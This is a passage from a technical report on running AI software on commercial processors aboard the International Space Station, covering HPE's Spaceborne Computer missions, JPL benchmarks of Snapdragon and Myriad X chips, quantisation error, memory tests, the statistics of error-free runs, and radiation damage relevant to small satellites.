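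The computer ran for less time than is usually quoted. Astronauts first switched it on in September 2017 and HPE switched it off on 22 April 2019, so it ran for at most 585 days, less interruptions. Smith's article gives "657 days of 24x7 operations", but that is about the time from launch to splashdown on 3 June 2019. An earlier article, Smith (2019), in *Supercomputing in Space*, gives 615 days, which is close to the time from launch to switch-off. The computer still ran well beyond the planned year, because cargo flights to the station were delayed.

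### How far the result reaches

The best evidence from outside HPE comes from NASA's Langley Research Center. During the extra months, a team there used the computer to run code related to landing on Mars. The code ran more than 2,000 times without a bit error, according to Smith's 2019 article. Most of the other claims about correct answers and error counts come from HPE staff, even where the ISS National Lab published them. NASA's medal confirms the speed and the year of operation.

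If each of the 50,000 runs is treated as an independent trial, the chance of a wrong answer is below about 1 in 17,000 per run, with 95% confidence. But all the runs came from the same two servers, so they are much weaker evidence of how long another server would last. Even if half of all such servers broke down within 585 days, there would be a one in four chance that both of HPE's survived. The mission showed that unmodified servers can work on the station for more than a year, but two servers are too few to give designers a usable failure rate.

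The comparison with the ground can't isolate the effect of the software, because the servers in orbit differed from the controls in radiation, weightlessness, power and cooling, and had been through a launch. HPE had no server in orbit without the software to measure that effect, and none outside the station's shielding to measure how much the hull helped.

The choice of parts may matter as much as the software, because software that slows a computer down or retires memory cannot help once the processor has been destroyed. NASA's *Commercial Off The Shelf (COTS) Digital Signal Processor Experienced Destructive Events* describes a ground test of a commercial data-acquisition board for another experiment. Engineers put the board in a proton beam to simulate radiation in the station's US laboratory, where HPE's servers later ran, and the board's signal processor suffered destructive failures.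 The beam delivered the equivalent of ten years' exposure, so the test was harsher than HPE's mission.

Goh said in 2019 that the station was "still in a somewhat protected orbit", and HPE has since looked for a harder test. HPE says it delivered Spaceborne Computer-4 in February 2026 for a lunar rover due to launch late that year. OrbitsEdge plans to put an HPE server in a satellite with 1,000 watts of power. That is several hundred times the power IPEX had, so the plan has little bearing on CubeSats.

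### Spaceborne Computer-2

HPE launched a successor in February 2021, and it started work in May. NASA allowed it twice the rack space, power and cooling of the first. One of its servers, an Edgeline EL4000, had a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks on the ground. The other, a ProLiant DL360, had two ordinary processors and more memory. HPE again used solid-state disks, despite the earlier failures. The angular momentum of spinning disks can affect a spacecraft, and Fernandez said the tests and certification they would have needed were too much to consider.

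About half of the hardware came back to Earth in 2023 for an update, according to SpaceNews, and returned to the station in January 2024. HPE (2024) lists 16 new drives with more than 130 TB of storage, up from a limit of 2 TB in earlier work. Four of the drives hold about nine tenths of the total. If those four were nearly full, the other twelve could not hold copies of their data, so the large drives would have to back each other up. HPE said it would check the system's health every day. Its mission pages don't give a count of failures since 2024, which would help show whether it has solved the disk problem.

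The extra storage lets researchers keep raw data aboard and analyse them again with a better model, which partly addresses the objection to deleting data after one analysis. But a satellite, unlike the station, has to launch with all its storage.

By April 2022, HPE had counted 24 completed experiments, many of which did not involve AI. Cornell University ran a program that simulates the 3D printing of metal parts and predicts whether they will deform or fail. The Finnish company Cumucore tested software for a 5G network, and students in India wrote programs to calculate fuel needs. Other experiments used trained models, including JPL's tests of neural networks that map disaster damage. The best-known result, the compact DNA analysis, depended more on having a fast computer near the sequencer than on AI.

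In one of the AI experiments, NASA and Microsoft used a model to look for damage in astronauts' gloves, which can wear or tear during spacewalks. The computer analysed photographs and video of recently worn gloves. If the model found possible damage, the computer sent NASA engineers a photograph with the place marked for review. HPE's account does not give the rate of false alarms, which an engineer can dismiss, or of missed tears, which are more dangerous.

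HPE also tested recovery from failures. In October 2021, its software moved a workload off a failed system and recovered in less than 30 seconds, according to HPE's *Accelerating space exploration with the Spaceborne Computer*. A satellite could use the same method only if it had room and power for a second computer.

Fernandez told SpaceNews in 2024 that HPE is not allowed to charge for the computer's services or run anything on it "in production", meaning as a service that people depend on. Its experiments are proofs of concept that can show a program runs in orbit, but nobody has had to rely on such a program every day for months.

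### Training across the link

One experiment used federated learning to train a model partly in orbit. In this method, each computer trains on its own data and shares only the model's parameters, the numbers it has learned. A central computer combines these and sends back an improved set. *Using Federated Learning to Overcome Data Gravity in Space* explains why this could help space medicine. Experiments on how spaceflight affects living things produce too much data to send to Earth, and there is too much related data on Earth to send up. HPE reports that the first run on the station took place in February 2024. HPE and NASA both describe the model as the first federated model to use data from both the station and Earth.

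HPE also linked the station's computer to Amazon's cloud, and the two exchanged parameters for hours before the values agreed. At first, the exchange ended whenever the station lost contact, so Fernandez wrote instructions that let it resume. A small satellite would need this ability. With the 40 minutes of contact a day in the earlier downlink example, an exchange that needs four hours of contact would take six days, even if the satellite sent nothing else.

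### Language models and SAP's tabular model

In August 2024 the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton announced that it had run a large language model on Spaceborne Computer-2. The team repeated the experiment four times with new questions and got repeatable responses, according to Via Satellite (2024). A later version, Space Llama, uses Meta's Llama 3.2 to answer astronauts' questions from technical documents. Reim reported in *Booz Allen, Meta Test ‘Space Llama’ AI System On Space Station* that Booz Allen and Meta called it "fully functional" after a test on 24 April 2025 and placed it at technology readiness level 8. The scale's nine levels describe how mature a technology is, not how often a model's answers are right.

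Booz Allen goes much further and says that built-in safeguards guarantee the model will "never hallucinate", or make things up. It says that its adjustments to the model removed all false responses, but it doesn't say how many questions it asked or who checked the answers. No finite test could support that guarantee, so an astronaut repairing equipment should still check the sources listed with each answer.

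SAP, a business software company, plans to use the computer for a task closer to running a spacecraft. Its SAP-RPT model makes predictions from tables of data, such as sensor readings over time. *From Orbit to Enterprise* (Bown, 2026) says the model will look for anomalies in the station's telemetry, estimate missing sensor values and predict faults. SAP says the model can do this without training on the new data. If so, it would be valuable on a new satellite, which has no fault history to learn from.

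The model had not run on the station when SAP announced the project on 27 October 2026. SAP expects to deploy it by early 2027, and Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, still described it as a plan three days later. In the announcement, an SAP vice president nevertheless calls the project "proof". SAP also says the model is about 50,000 times more energy-efficient than leading language models. A satellite designer would learn more from a comparison with the simple limits and small statistical models that could do the same job, since those also use very little energy.

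### Other computers on the station

Besides HPE's servers, other computers on the station test commercial hardware or software for use in orbit. Axiom Space's AxDCU-1, a small prototype data centre launched in 2025, also works inside the station. STP-H9-SCENIC, a NASA experiment launched in 2023, is mounted outside and carries low-power AI accelerators, chips designed to run neural networks. It is the closer model for a small satellite because its chips need little power and it works without the shielding of the crew's modules.

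## Neural networks on phone and camera processors aboard the station

Between 2021 and 2023, HPE, JPL and Ubotica, an Irish company that makes software for running neural networks on satellites, tested two kinds of chip that a CubeSat could carry. They connected two Qualcomm Snapdragon 855 boards and two Intel Myriad X chips by USB to HPE's Spaceborne Computer-2, whose own servers are far too large for a CubeSat.

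The Snapdragon 855, which Qualcomm designed for phones, combines an eight-core central processor (CPU), a graphics processor (GPU), a digital signal processor (DSP) for fast repetitive arithmetic, and circuits specialised for neural networks. The Myriad X is a vision chip for devices such as cameras. It succeeded the Myriad 2, which ran the cloud filter on Φ-Sat-1. Neither the Snapdragon 855 nor the Myriad X is radiation-hardened. Dunkel, Swope and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications* that plugging them into HPE's computer did not make them space-grade.

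### From a laptop to orbit

The chips went up with the servers, and HPE kept two more of each kind on the ground. Every model passed through the same steps:

1. JPL and Ubotica converted the trained model to the chip's format, ran it on their own chips and compared the output with a laptop's.
2. JPL repeated the test on HPE's ground testbed.
3. HPE ran JPL's test script on a second ground computer, which it used to rehearse flights.
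4. HPE uploaded the model and the test data to the station, ran the script there and sent the results to JPL.

The chip versions, models and data were the same throughout. If an answer changed only at the last step, the team could suspect radiation or launch damage, because the conversion had already passed on the ground.

A program on the server, called the test harness, copied code and data to a chip, started the run, collected the results and rebooted the chip if the run took too long. *Benchmarking Space Mission Applications On The Snapdragon Processor On-board The ISS* (Swope, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a spacecraft whose main computer hands heavy work to a faster coprocessor. A small satellite could use the same arrangement, with a slow, dependable computer controlling a fast chip that it can restart.

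### Speed and power compared with flight processors

JPL compared the Snapdragon with two radiation-hardened processors: the RAD750, which runs the Curiosity and Perseverance rovers, and the GR740, a newer four-core design that JPL uses in a small computer called Sabertooth. *Benchmarking Remote Sensing Image Processing and Mission Planning Applications on the Snapdragon* (Swope, Mirza and colleagues, 2022) reports all three processors' scores on Dhrystone, an old benchmark of simple operations. The Snapdragon's CPU scored 138,255 million instructions per second, compared with 1,836 for the GR740 and 500 for the RAD750. By this measure, the phone chip is 75 times as fast as the GR740 and 277 times as fast as the RAD750.

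Real programs gained less, and the gain varied widely. These are the times that Swope and colleagues reported in 2023:

| Program | Snapdragon CPU | Sabertooth (GR740) | RAD750 | Snapdragon's lead over RAD750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest for storm clouds, per pixel | 0.0025 ms | 0.013 ms | 0.006 ms | 2.4× |
| Random forest for lava, per pixel | 0.057 ms | 0.725 ms | 1.075 ms | 19× |
| Small neural network for storm clouds, per pixel | 0.0027 ms | 0.108 ms | 0.14 ms | 52× |
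| Choosing storms to observe, per time step | 20 ms | 1,500 ms | 2,800 ms | 140× |

One reason for the difference is that the Dhrystone score adds up all eight cores, while most of these programs used only one. Another is that the storm-cloud models ran in Python on the Snapdragon but in C, which is usually much faster, on the hardened processors. The Snapdragon's true lead on those two rows is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

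On the test set of four million pixels, the lava detector would take just under four minutes on the Snapdragon and 72 minutes on the RAD750. Each time step in the storm-choosing program represented two seconds of flight, so the RAD750, at 2.8 seconds a step, would fall steadily behind. But that time covers several versions of the program, run for comparison. A satellite would need only one, and the RAD750 might keep up with the simplest.

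The Snapdragon was faster than the Sabertooth and the RAD750 without drawing much more power. JPL listed the Snapdragon at 5 watts, the Sabertooth at 3, and the RAD750 at 10 or more, though it marked the last figure as uncertain. At those figures, the lava test would use about 1,100 joules on the Snapdragon and 8,700 on the Sabertooth. In *Flight Validating Artificial Intelligence Software on the Qualcomm Snapdragon Processor*, Mirza (2021) measured the power a compression program drew as it used more cores. One core drew 2.4 watts and all eight drew 6 watts, but the eight cores compressed data 4.6 times as fast. Using all eight therefore took less energy per image, provided the satellite could supply the higher peak power. A CubeSat as small as IPEX would have to store charge in its battery to run even one core.

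JPL also timed planning software, which engineers program by hand, as they did with the CASPER planner on Earth Observing-1. A planner called MEXEC produced a multi-day schedule for a proposed lander on Jupiter's moon Europa in 1.6 seconds on the Snapdragon and 92 seconds on the Sabertooth. The difference could matter a good deal to a lander that has to replan whenever an activity overruns. The scheduler that ground staff use for the Perseverance rover solved 800 one-day planning problems in 1,200 seconds on one core and 500 seconds on all eight, which is only 2.4 times as fast.

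A third planner, CLASP, took 1,400 seconds to schedule two weeks of observations. In *Benchmarking Planning Applications on the Qualcomm Snapdragon*, Mirza, Swope and Chien (2021) expected it to run much faster on the GPU because it spends much of its time on geometric calculations that suit GPUs. A year later, Swope and colleagues reported no speed-up from the GPU, an example of how poorly peak ratings predict what a particular program will gain.

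None of these comparisons includes a deep neural network on the RAD750. JPL's flood-mapping network, for instance, could not run on it, according to *Benchmarking Deep Learning, Instrument Processing, and Mission Planning Applications on Edge Processors* (Dunkel, Swope and colleagues, 2023). Hardened chips may soon catch up, though. In 2026 JPL began testing a new one for NASA with 500 times the performance of the hardened chips now in use, according to Universe Today's *NASA's Next-Generation AI Processor Passes Early Testing*. NASA has not yet certified it for flight. If its price and power consumption suit small satellites, their designers will have much less reason to accept the risks of a phone chip.

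### Fitting a network into eight bits

A trained network consists mostly of numbers, which a laptop usually stores in 32 bits each. The Snapdragon's DSP and neural-network circuits work only with whole numbers of eight bits, so the team had to quantise its models, meaning store their numbers at lower precision. A common method is to choose a scale *s* and an offset *z* and replace each number *x* with

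*q* = round(*x* / *s*) + *z*

An eight-bit *q* can take 256 values, from 0 to 255. If the numbers in one layer of a network lie between −1 and 1.55, then setting *s* = 0.01 and *z* = 100 maps −1 to 0 and 1.55 to 255. The number 0.347 becomes round(34.7) + 100 = 135. Reversing the formula gives *s*(*q* − *z*) = 0.35, an error of 0.003. The rounding error for any number in this range is at most 0.005.

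Errors of that size change an answer only when two candidates are nearly tied. If a network gives "wheel" a score of 0.504 and "wheel tracks" 0.496, both scores become 150 and their order is lost. Rounding errors in the early layers also carry through to the later ones and can reverse the order of two close scores.

Unusually large numbers do more harm because they force coarser rounding on every other number in the layer. If the same layer also contains the value 24.5, the scale must increase to 0.1 to cover it, with an offset of 10. The number 0.347 then comes back as 0.3, an error about sixteen times as large as before.

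The Myriad X avoids this problem by using 16-bit floating-point numbers, known as half precision. Each number has its own exponent, as in scientific notation, so a large value doesn't affect the precision of a small one. Half-precision numbers take twice as much memory as eight-bit numbers.

### The trade between speed and precision

The clearest test of this trade-off used a network that sorts Curiosity rover photographs into 19 classes, such as drill holes, loose rocks and wheel tracks. NASA already uses the network on the ground to make its public image archive searchable. In *Testing Mars Rover, Spectral Unmixing, and Ship Detection Neural Networks*, Dunkel, Swope and colleagues (2022) ran it on 602 test images and counted how many labels differed from those the network produced on a laptop.

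They did not publish energy figures for the rover network. The figures below are for a similar network for images taken from Mars orbit, which Dunkel, Swope and colleagues (2022) tested in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Inference of Remote Sensing Imagery on the Qualcomm Snapdragon*. Both networks are retrained versions of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and their running times on these chips differ by less than 2%.

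| Processor | Time per rover image | Rover labels changed | Energy per orbiter image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon CPU | 86.6 ms | 0 of 602 | 0.5 J |
| Snapdragon GPU | 16.2 ms | 1 of 602 | 0.051 J |
| Snapdragon DSP | 7.6 ms | 15 of 602 | 0.016 J |
| Myriad X | 16.1 ms | 3 of 602 | 0.032 J |

The DSP was eleven times as fast as the CPU and used about a thirtieth of the energy, but it changed 2.5% of the labels. The Myriad X took twice as long and used twice as much energy as the DSP, but changed only 0.5% of the labels.

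Gardill and colleagues note that the discrepancies in JPL's results are differences from the laptop's output, which may itself have been wrong, so a changed label is not necessarily an error. The 15 changes could have raised or lowered the network's accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. A change of that size may be harmless in an image archive, but the designers of Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter had to keep wrongful deletions to 1.2% of all images. A team with such a strict limit would need to check the converted model's output against correct labels as well as against a laptop's output.

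Whether the extra speed is worth the changes depends on the deadline. These networks take images of 227 by 227 pixels, so a picture the size of Φ-Sat-2's, 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, would have to be split into about 324 tiles. At the speeds in the table, the DSP would classify all the tiles in 2.5 seconds, the Myriad X in 5.2 and the CPU in 28. Only the DSP would meet DISCO2's tightest deadline of 4.4 seconds per picture. If the satellite could analyse its pictures during the rest of the orbit, all three processors would be fast enough, and the main reason to avoid the CPU would be its energy use.

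Classifying the 324 small images on the Myriad X would use about 10 joules, which a CubeSat can easily supply. But this excludes the energy the chip uses while idle. If a board drew 1 watt when idle and received one small image a minute, it would use nearly two thousand times as much energy idling as classifying. A satellite should therefore save up its images, process them together and switch the chip off afterwards.

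Model size is a more awkward problem. Buckley and Dunkel (2022) report in *Benchmarking Deep Learning On a Myriad X Processor* that the converted rover network took up 121 MB on the Myriad X. The station could receive a file of that size, but sending it over SpIRIT's slow uplink would take between 20 months and more than three years. Smaller networks were available, such as Buckley and Dunkel's 4.3 MB flood-mapping network, which labels individual pixels in radar images instead of assigning one label to a whole image.

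The flood network also matched its original more closely with fewer bits. JPL tested it on images of Houston after Hurricane Harvey, where it had to separate flooded ground from dry. The Snapdragon's eight-bit version changed 0.4% of the pixels, while the Myriad X's half-precision (16-bit) version changed 0.7%. This is perhaps because the conversion software also alters how a network calculates, so a team has to test each model on the chip it intends to fly. Speed mattered little because the task needed only about five image patches a second, and even the Snapdragon's CPU managed 20.

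### Where the accelerators failed

A network that labels terrain in pictures from Curiosity's navigation cameras gave the worst result among JPL's own models. JPL had developed it to help the rover's planners assess hazards. The team could not quantise the network in advance, so the Snapdragon had to quantise it while loading, which took more time and memory. The DSP then processed an image in 192 milliseconds, against 6,235 on the CPU, but 9.3% of the pixels did not match the laptop's output.

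That is about 24,000 pixels in a 513 by 513 image. The average does not show whether they lay in open sand or along the edge of a rock, which is more important for a rover than the percentage. The GPU was safer, with 0.4% of pixels changed, but it took 2,233 milliseconds. The Myriad X could not run some of the network's layers, so it was not an option.

Two small networks ran faster on a CPU than on the other processors tested. One, which estimates the proportions of coral, algae and sand in a single pixel from its spectrum, took 15 milliseconds on the Snapdragon's CPU, 39 on the DSP and 270 on the GPU. The other, which reconstructs a detailed spectrum from a coarse one, took 21 milliseconds on the CPU and 45 on the accelerator. Dunkel and colleagues attribute this to the models' small size and to their processing one pixel at a time. Handing work to an accelerator takes time, and a small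 calculation may not save enough time to make up for it.

The coral network also lost precision on the DSP, where its estimates typically differed from the laptop's by 0.05, or five percentage points of cover. Dunkel and colleagues call this error small, but it may be too large for a scientist trying to detect a five-point decline in a reef. The CPU reproduced the laptop's estimates with no measurable error and was also faster than the DSP for this model.

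On the Snapdragon's neural-network interface, every one of MobileNet's labels changed. Google designed this compact network for phones, so an engineer might well choose it for a small satellite. Dunkel and colleagues suggest that its internal values vary too widely to quantise well, the problem that the value of 24.5 caused in the example above. MobileNet was also the slowest of the seven standard networks in that test, at 60 milliseconds, although it had the fewest parameters. ResNet50, with six times as many parameters, took 10 milliseconds, and 6% of its labels changed.

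Half precision may avoid the problem. Ubotica built a ship detector around MobileNetV2, a later version of the same design, and it produced the expected results on the Myriad X. It processed 7.6 images of 320 by 320 pixels per second, compared with 4.7 on the Myriad 2.

A large, regular calculation can still run slowly on the DSP if it isn't a neural network. JPL tested compression software on data for EMIT, an instrument on the station that maps mineral dust. The software must compress 23.1 million samples a second to keep up with the instrument. A later version reached 70.8 million on the Snapdragon's CPU but only 5.4 million on its DSP.

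### Looking for errors in memory

Checking for wrong labels can miss radiation errors, because a particle can flip a bit in one of a network's millions of numbers without changing any of its answers. So the team also ran programs that wrote known values into the chips' memory and checked whether they had changed.

Ubotica's program checked all 512 MB of the Myriad X's main memory in three ways. The first test wrote each location's address into that location and read everything back. Because every location should hold a different value, this can reveal a fault that sends data to the wrong place. The second test did the same with every 0 in the addresses changed to 1 and every 1 to 0. A permanently stuck bit will fail one of these two tests, because each bit has to hold a 0 in one and a 1 in the other.

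The third was a marching test. The program wrote the same value everywhere, starting with all zeros, and changed one more bit to 1 in each round until all were ones. Then it changed them back one at a time. With four-bit values, the sequence would be 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111, 1111, 0111, 0011, 0001, 0000. Before writing each new value, the program checked that the old one was intact. The actual test used 32-bit values, so it took 64 steps after the first.

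These tests are best at finding permanent damage, because the program reads the values back soon after writing them. Leaving the data in place for longer helps catch occasional flipped bits. JPL's program for the Snapdragon filled 3 GB (half of the board's memory), waited one orbit (about 90 minutes) and then checked for changes. A second version filled, checked and cleared 3 GB as many times as it could. The team ran both over six orbits, a total of nine hours.

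None of the memory tests found an error. Dunkel and colleagues found no difference between the networks' outputs on the ground and in orbit, and Buckley and Dunkel counted no incorrect bits in the Myriad X's results.

### What nine clean hours can rule out

A test without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero, only that it is unlikely to be high. Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

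(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule also applies to errors that occur at random over time. If none appears in a period *T*, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*T*.

For the Snapdragon's memory, *T* was nine hours, so the result is consistent with up to one error every three hours in 3 GB, or eight a day. To lower that limit to one a day, the team would have needed three days without an error. The team published the result in June 2022, when the boards had been running on the station for about a year.

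The Snapdragon ran the rover classifier nine times. The rule of three is only approximate for so few runs. By the exact formula, the chance that a run would produce at least one wrong output could have been as high as 28% without making nine clean runs very surprising. This limit is 13% for the flood network, which the Snapdragon had run 21 times by 2023, and 63% for the coral network, which had three runs.

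A failure rate near these limits is unlikely. The rover classifier processed 602 images in each run, so a 28% failure rate per run would mean one wrong output in about 1,800 images. The two rover classifiers, the storm-cloud classifiers, the flood network and the coral network ran at least 51 times in total on the Snapdragon. If all those runs were equally likely to fail, the upper limit on the failure rate per run would be about 6%.

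More runs would have taken little computing time. At 7.6 milliseconds an image, all nine runs of the rover classifier would have kept the DSP busy for 41 seconds, which leaves very little time for a particle to strike during a calculation. At 6 milliseconds a patch on the Myriad X, 3,000 runs of the flood network would take about 18 hours and, if none failed, would lower the limit on the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. The team may have had other reasons to stop, since it shared the computer with many experiments and its own experiment was on hold by June 2023.

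The 2022 papers also don't report how often the test harness had to reboot a chip. For a satellite, a chip that stops responding can be as serious as one that gives a wrong answer, and comparing finished outputs would not detect the hang.

An older Snapdragon processor, the 801, has had more problems on Mars. It is part of the unit on the Perseverance rover that relayed messages to the Ingenuity helicopter. NASA reports that this unit is more than 100 times as fast as the rover's main computers. *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* (Nash, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to calculate the rover's position from photographs. In January 2025, two calculations from the same photographs gave answers one millimetre apart. Further tests found small, random corruption in memory across six runs.

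The leading explanation was that some bits had become stuck or weak. This kind of memory stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to renew it many times a second. Radiation speeds up the leak until some bits lose their charge before the chip can renew it. This damage builds up over years, so nine hours of testing early in a chip's life are unlikely to reveal it.

Radiation is even harsher in higher orbits. Nash and colleagues report a simulation of the Snapdragon 801 under near-worst-case conditions in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up. It predicted about 4,300 flipped bits a day in 1.55 GiB of memory. The station test results imply no more than eight a day in nearly twice as much memory. The station test used a different chip, but a difference that large is a good reason not to apply its result to other orbits without more testing.

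### The same answers to stored questions

All of the networks on the station ran on stored data for which the team already had the expected output. The rover classifiers, for example, sorted old photographs of Mars. These tests checked whether a chip in orbit produced the same output as the same kind of chip on the ground, but they could not show whether that output was correct.

Quantising MobileNet, for example, changed every label it produced on the ground. If the quantised model had produced the same useless labels in orbit, comparing the two sets would have shown no discrepancy.

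Ubotica tested on the ground how well its ship detector recognised ships. On SPOT satellite images kept out of training, the detector scored 0.918, where 1 means perfect overlap with the ships that people had marked. The run on the station showed that the Myriad X still calculated correctly there, but it did not test how the detector would handle another camera, a badly exposed picture or a kind of harbour missing from the training data. Φ-Sat-2's marine detector failed when it had to handle images unlike its training data.

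The networks also had no control over a spacecraft. Their output was not used to point a camera, delete an image or change a schedule, so a mistake could do no harm and nobody had to design a safe response to one. A team can test this kind of control and the handling of mistakes only by giving a model new images from a working camera and letting the satellite act on the result, as JPL and Ubotica later did with the CubeSat CogniSAT-6.

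## Radiation and the step from the station to a small satellite

The chips that JPL tested on the station would face more radiation on a small satellite. Their success on the station is better evidence that they can resist some kinds of radiation damage than others.

### Three kinds of damage

Total dose is the energy that radiation deposits in a chip over its lifetime. Engineers measure it in rads (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram) or krad (thousands of rads). The radiation traps charge in the chip's insulating layers, which makes transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage until part of the chip fails permanently.

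A single energetic particle can cause a single-event upset by leaving a trail of charge that changes a bit in memory or a signal in the processor. The chip is undamaged, but the program may continue with a wrong number. If the bit helps to control the chip, the processor can hang until something restarts it. Engineers call this a functional interrupt.

Latch-up is a short circuit that a particle triggers inside a chip. Current then flows through a small area and heats it until the power is turned off. According to Wang, Myint and colleagues in *Shields Up! Software Radiation Protection for Commodity Hardware in Space*, the heat damages a processor after about five minutes. A reboot that leaves the power on may not clear the fault.

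Newer chips usually withstand a higher total dose of radiation because their transistors are smaller. But *Fault-tolerant satellite computing with modern semiconductors* (Fuchs, 2019) explains that smaller transistors also make it possible for one particle to upset several neighbouring bits.

### How much the station's orbit and hull help

The station orbits at about 400 km and stays within 52 degrees of the equator. SpIRIT flies at 550 km and passes close to both poles, where the Earth's magnetic field gives less protection from radiation. The field and the thin upper atmosphere also protect much less as altitude increases. Both spacecraft cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where the field is weak. According to Fuchs, a satellite there can encounter up to 10,000 times as many high-energy protons as elsewhere on its orbit.

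For SpIRIT's AI computer, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues calculated a dose of 2 krad over two years behind 3 mm of aluminium. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) estimate 150 rad a year for a near-polar orbit at about 650 km, but behind 10 mm. By these figures, SpIRIT's computer would receive almost seven times as much a year, despite its lower orbit. HPE's and JPL's accounts of their station experiments don't include a dose, but it was presumably lower, since the equipment sat inside the hull in a lower orbit.

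A CubeSat can't simply use the thicker shield. A 10 mm aluminium shell around a one-unit CubeSat would weigh about 1.3 kg, as much as some whole satellites of that size, and would fill half the satellite's volume.

Shielding also reduces upsets much less than it reduces total dose, because the particles that cause upsets often have enough energy to pass through it. Austin, Major and colleagues (2025) believe, in *Single-event upset simulation and detection in configuration memory*, that the station's hull and an aluminium case stop only a small part of this radiation. The station is therefore a reasonable place to study upsets but a poor one to study total dose. Upsets are probably less frequent there than in a higher, polar orbit.

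Without a crew, a satellite also needs hardware or software that restarts the computer automatically, and it can replace a failed part only if it carries a spare.

### What a flipped bit does to a network

A computer stores an ordinary 32-bit weight as one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and 23 fraction bits *f*. Its value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(*e* − 127) × (1 + *f*)

For a weight of 0.5, *s* and *f* are 0 and *e* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the top exponent bit, *e* becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. That value will dominate almost any sum that includes it. Flipping the next bit from 1 to 0 instead makes the weight practically zero, which may barely affect a large network. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by less than one ten-millionth.

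Eight-bit weights are safer in this respect. With the scale of 0.01 and offset of 100 used earlier, the computer stores 0.35 as 135, or 10000111. Flipping the top bit gives 7, which represents −0.93. The weight changes by 1.28, the largest change a single flip can cause at this scale. Quantisation somewhat reduced the precision of JPL's networks, but it also limits the damage from a flipped bit.

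*Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) tested the effect of bit flips on a network for detecting anomalies in satellite data. Flips in the exponent bits caused most of the loss of performance, and flips from 0 to 1 caused more than flips from 1 to 0. Flips in the fraction bits caused no loss of performance.

How long an error lasts also matters. A particle that disturbs a calculation may spoil the result for one image, but a flipped bit in a stored weight affects every later image until the computer reloads the network.

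Most bit flips hit memory where they do no harm. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a small network running on a reprogrammable chip in a neutron beam. The beam flipped a bit in the weight memory about every 46 seconds, but the network used only 4% of that memory, so a flip that could affect the network came about every 20 minutes. Likewise, in the larger 512 MB memory of a Myriad X, a random flip would have a 0.4% chance of hitting a 2.1 MB network like Φ-Sat-1's cloud filter. Flips in the other 99.6% could still do harm, though, because some of that memory may hold the programs that keep the computer running.

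Wang and colleagues give a much worse figure, a drop in a model's accuracy from 85% to 10% after a single upset. But the study they cite for it is about attackers who choose which bits to flip, whereas radiation flips them at random.

In Google's proton test of its Trillium TPU, a data-centre chip, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues measured errors in a whole working system. They ran a transformer, the type of network behind language models, while the beam was on. About once per 17 rad, the chip produced a wrong result without warning. At 150 rad a year, that is about nine silent errors a year, or roughly one in three million answers if the chip gives one answer a second. The TPU's memory had an uncorrectable error about every 44 rad, which means three or four a year. The host computer would crash about once every 17 months at the rates measured for its processor and memory.

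One silent error in three million is probably acceptable for sorting images. The team leaves open whether it is acceptable for training, where an error can spread into later calculations. The beam also contained only protons, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of the heavier ions in cosmic rays, which are more likely to cause latch-up.

### Radiation tests of chips that fit a CubeSat

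Other teams have tested accelerators that need far less power. The numbers in the latch-up column below are the energy an ion deposits along its path, in MeV·cm²/mg. Higher values mean a harder test.

| Chip | Total dose | Latch-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | No effect up to 49 krad | None up to 8.8 | Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues |
| Myriad X, in a USB stick | No effect up to 10 krad, first failures at about 20 | None up to 49.3 | Casey and colleagues |
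| Coral Edge TPU | Normal at 25 krad, failed after 30 if powered | None up to 57.3 | Casey and colleagues |
| Jetson Nano | Tolerates more than 20 krad | No figure | Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues |

At SpIRIT's rate of 1 krad a year, even 10 krad would take ten years to build up, so total dose looks like a minor problem for a short mission in low orbit. *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs* (Casey, Wyrwas and Austin, 2022) describes tests of the Myriad X and Google's Coral chip carried out for NASA. At the highest doses, the devices lost their USB connection, but the accuracy of the models they ran had not changed. The AI chip may therefore not be the first part to fail, so a satellite team should test the whole board.

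The latch-up results are encouraging but less conclusive. The Myriad 2 test stopped at a low value. In the hardest Myriad X test, the ions may not have travelled far enough into the chip, so other effects remain possible.

Casey and colleagues found functional interrupts in both chips they tested. Some made the device hang, while others left it running but misclassifying images until someone reset it. Based on the heavy-ion results, they expect one interrupt every 12 days for the Myriad X and every 59 days for the Coral chip in geostationary orbit or deep space when the Sun is quiet. Rates in low orbit will differ because the Earth's magnetic field deflects many heavy ions but traps protons. Even at the Myriad X's deep-space rate, a nine-hour test like JPL's memory check on the station would have only a 3% chance of catching an interrupt.

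### Protections and what they cost

Error-correcting memory, which HPE's servers had, typically adds eight check bits to every group of 64 data bits, so it needs an eighth more memory. In a process called scrubbing, the computer regularly reads through its memory and repairs correctable errors before a second particle hits the same group. This takes some time and energy.

Both methods can fail if one particle flips several bits in a group. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) assumes in its simulations that about a third of strikes flip more than one bit. Memory designers reduce the problem by putting neighbouring bits in different groups. Error correction in the main memory does not protect the processor's own circuits or, in many commercial chips, its cache, the small fast memory next to the cores.

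A watchdog timer restarts the computer unless the software resets the timer at regular intervals. It is inexpensive and removes the need for an astronaut to switch the power off and on, but each restart loses unfinished work. It also responds only when the computer has stopped, so it would miss an accelerator that keeps running but classifies every image wrongly.

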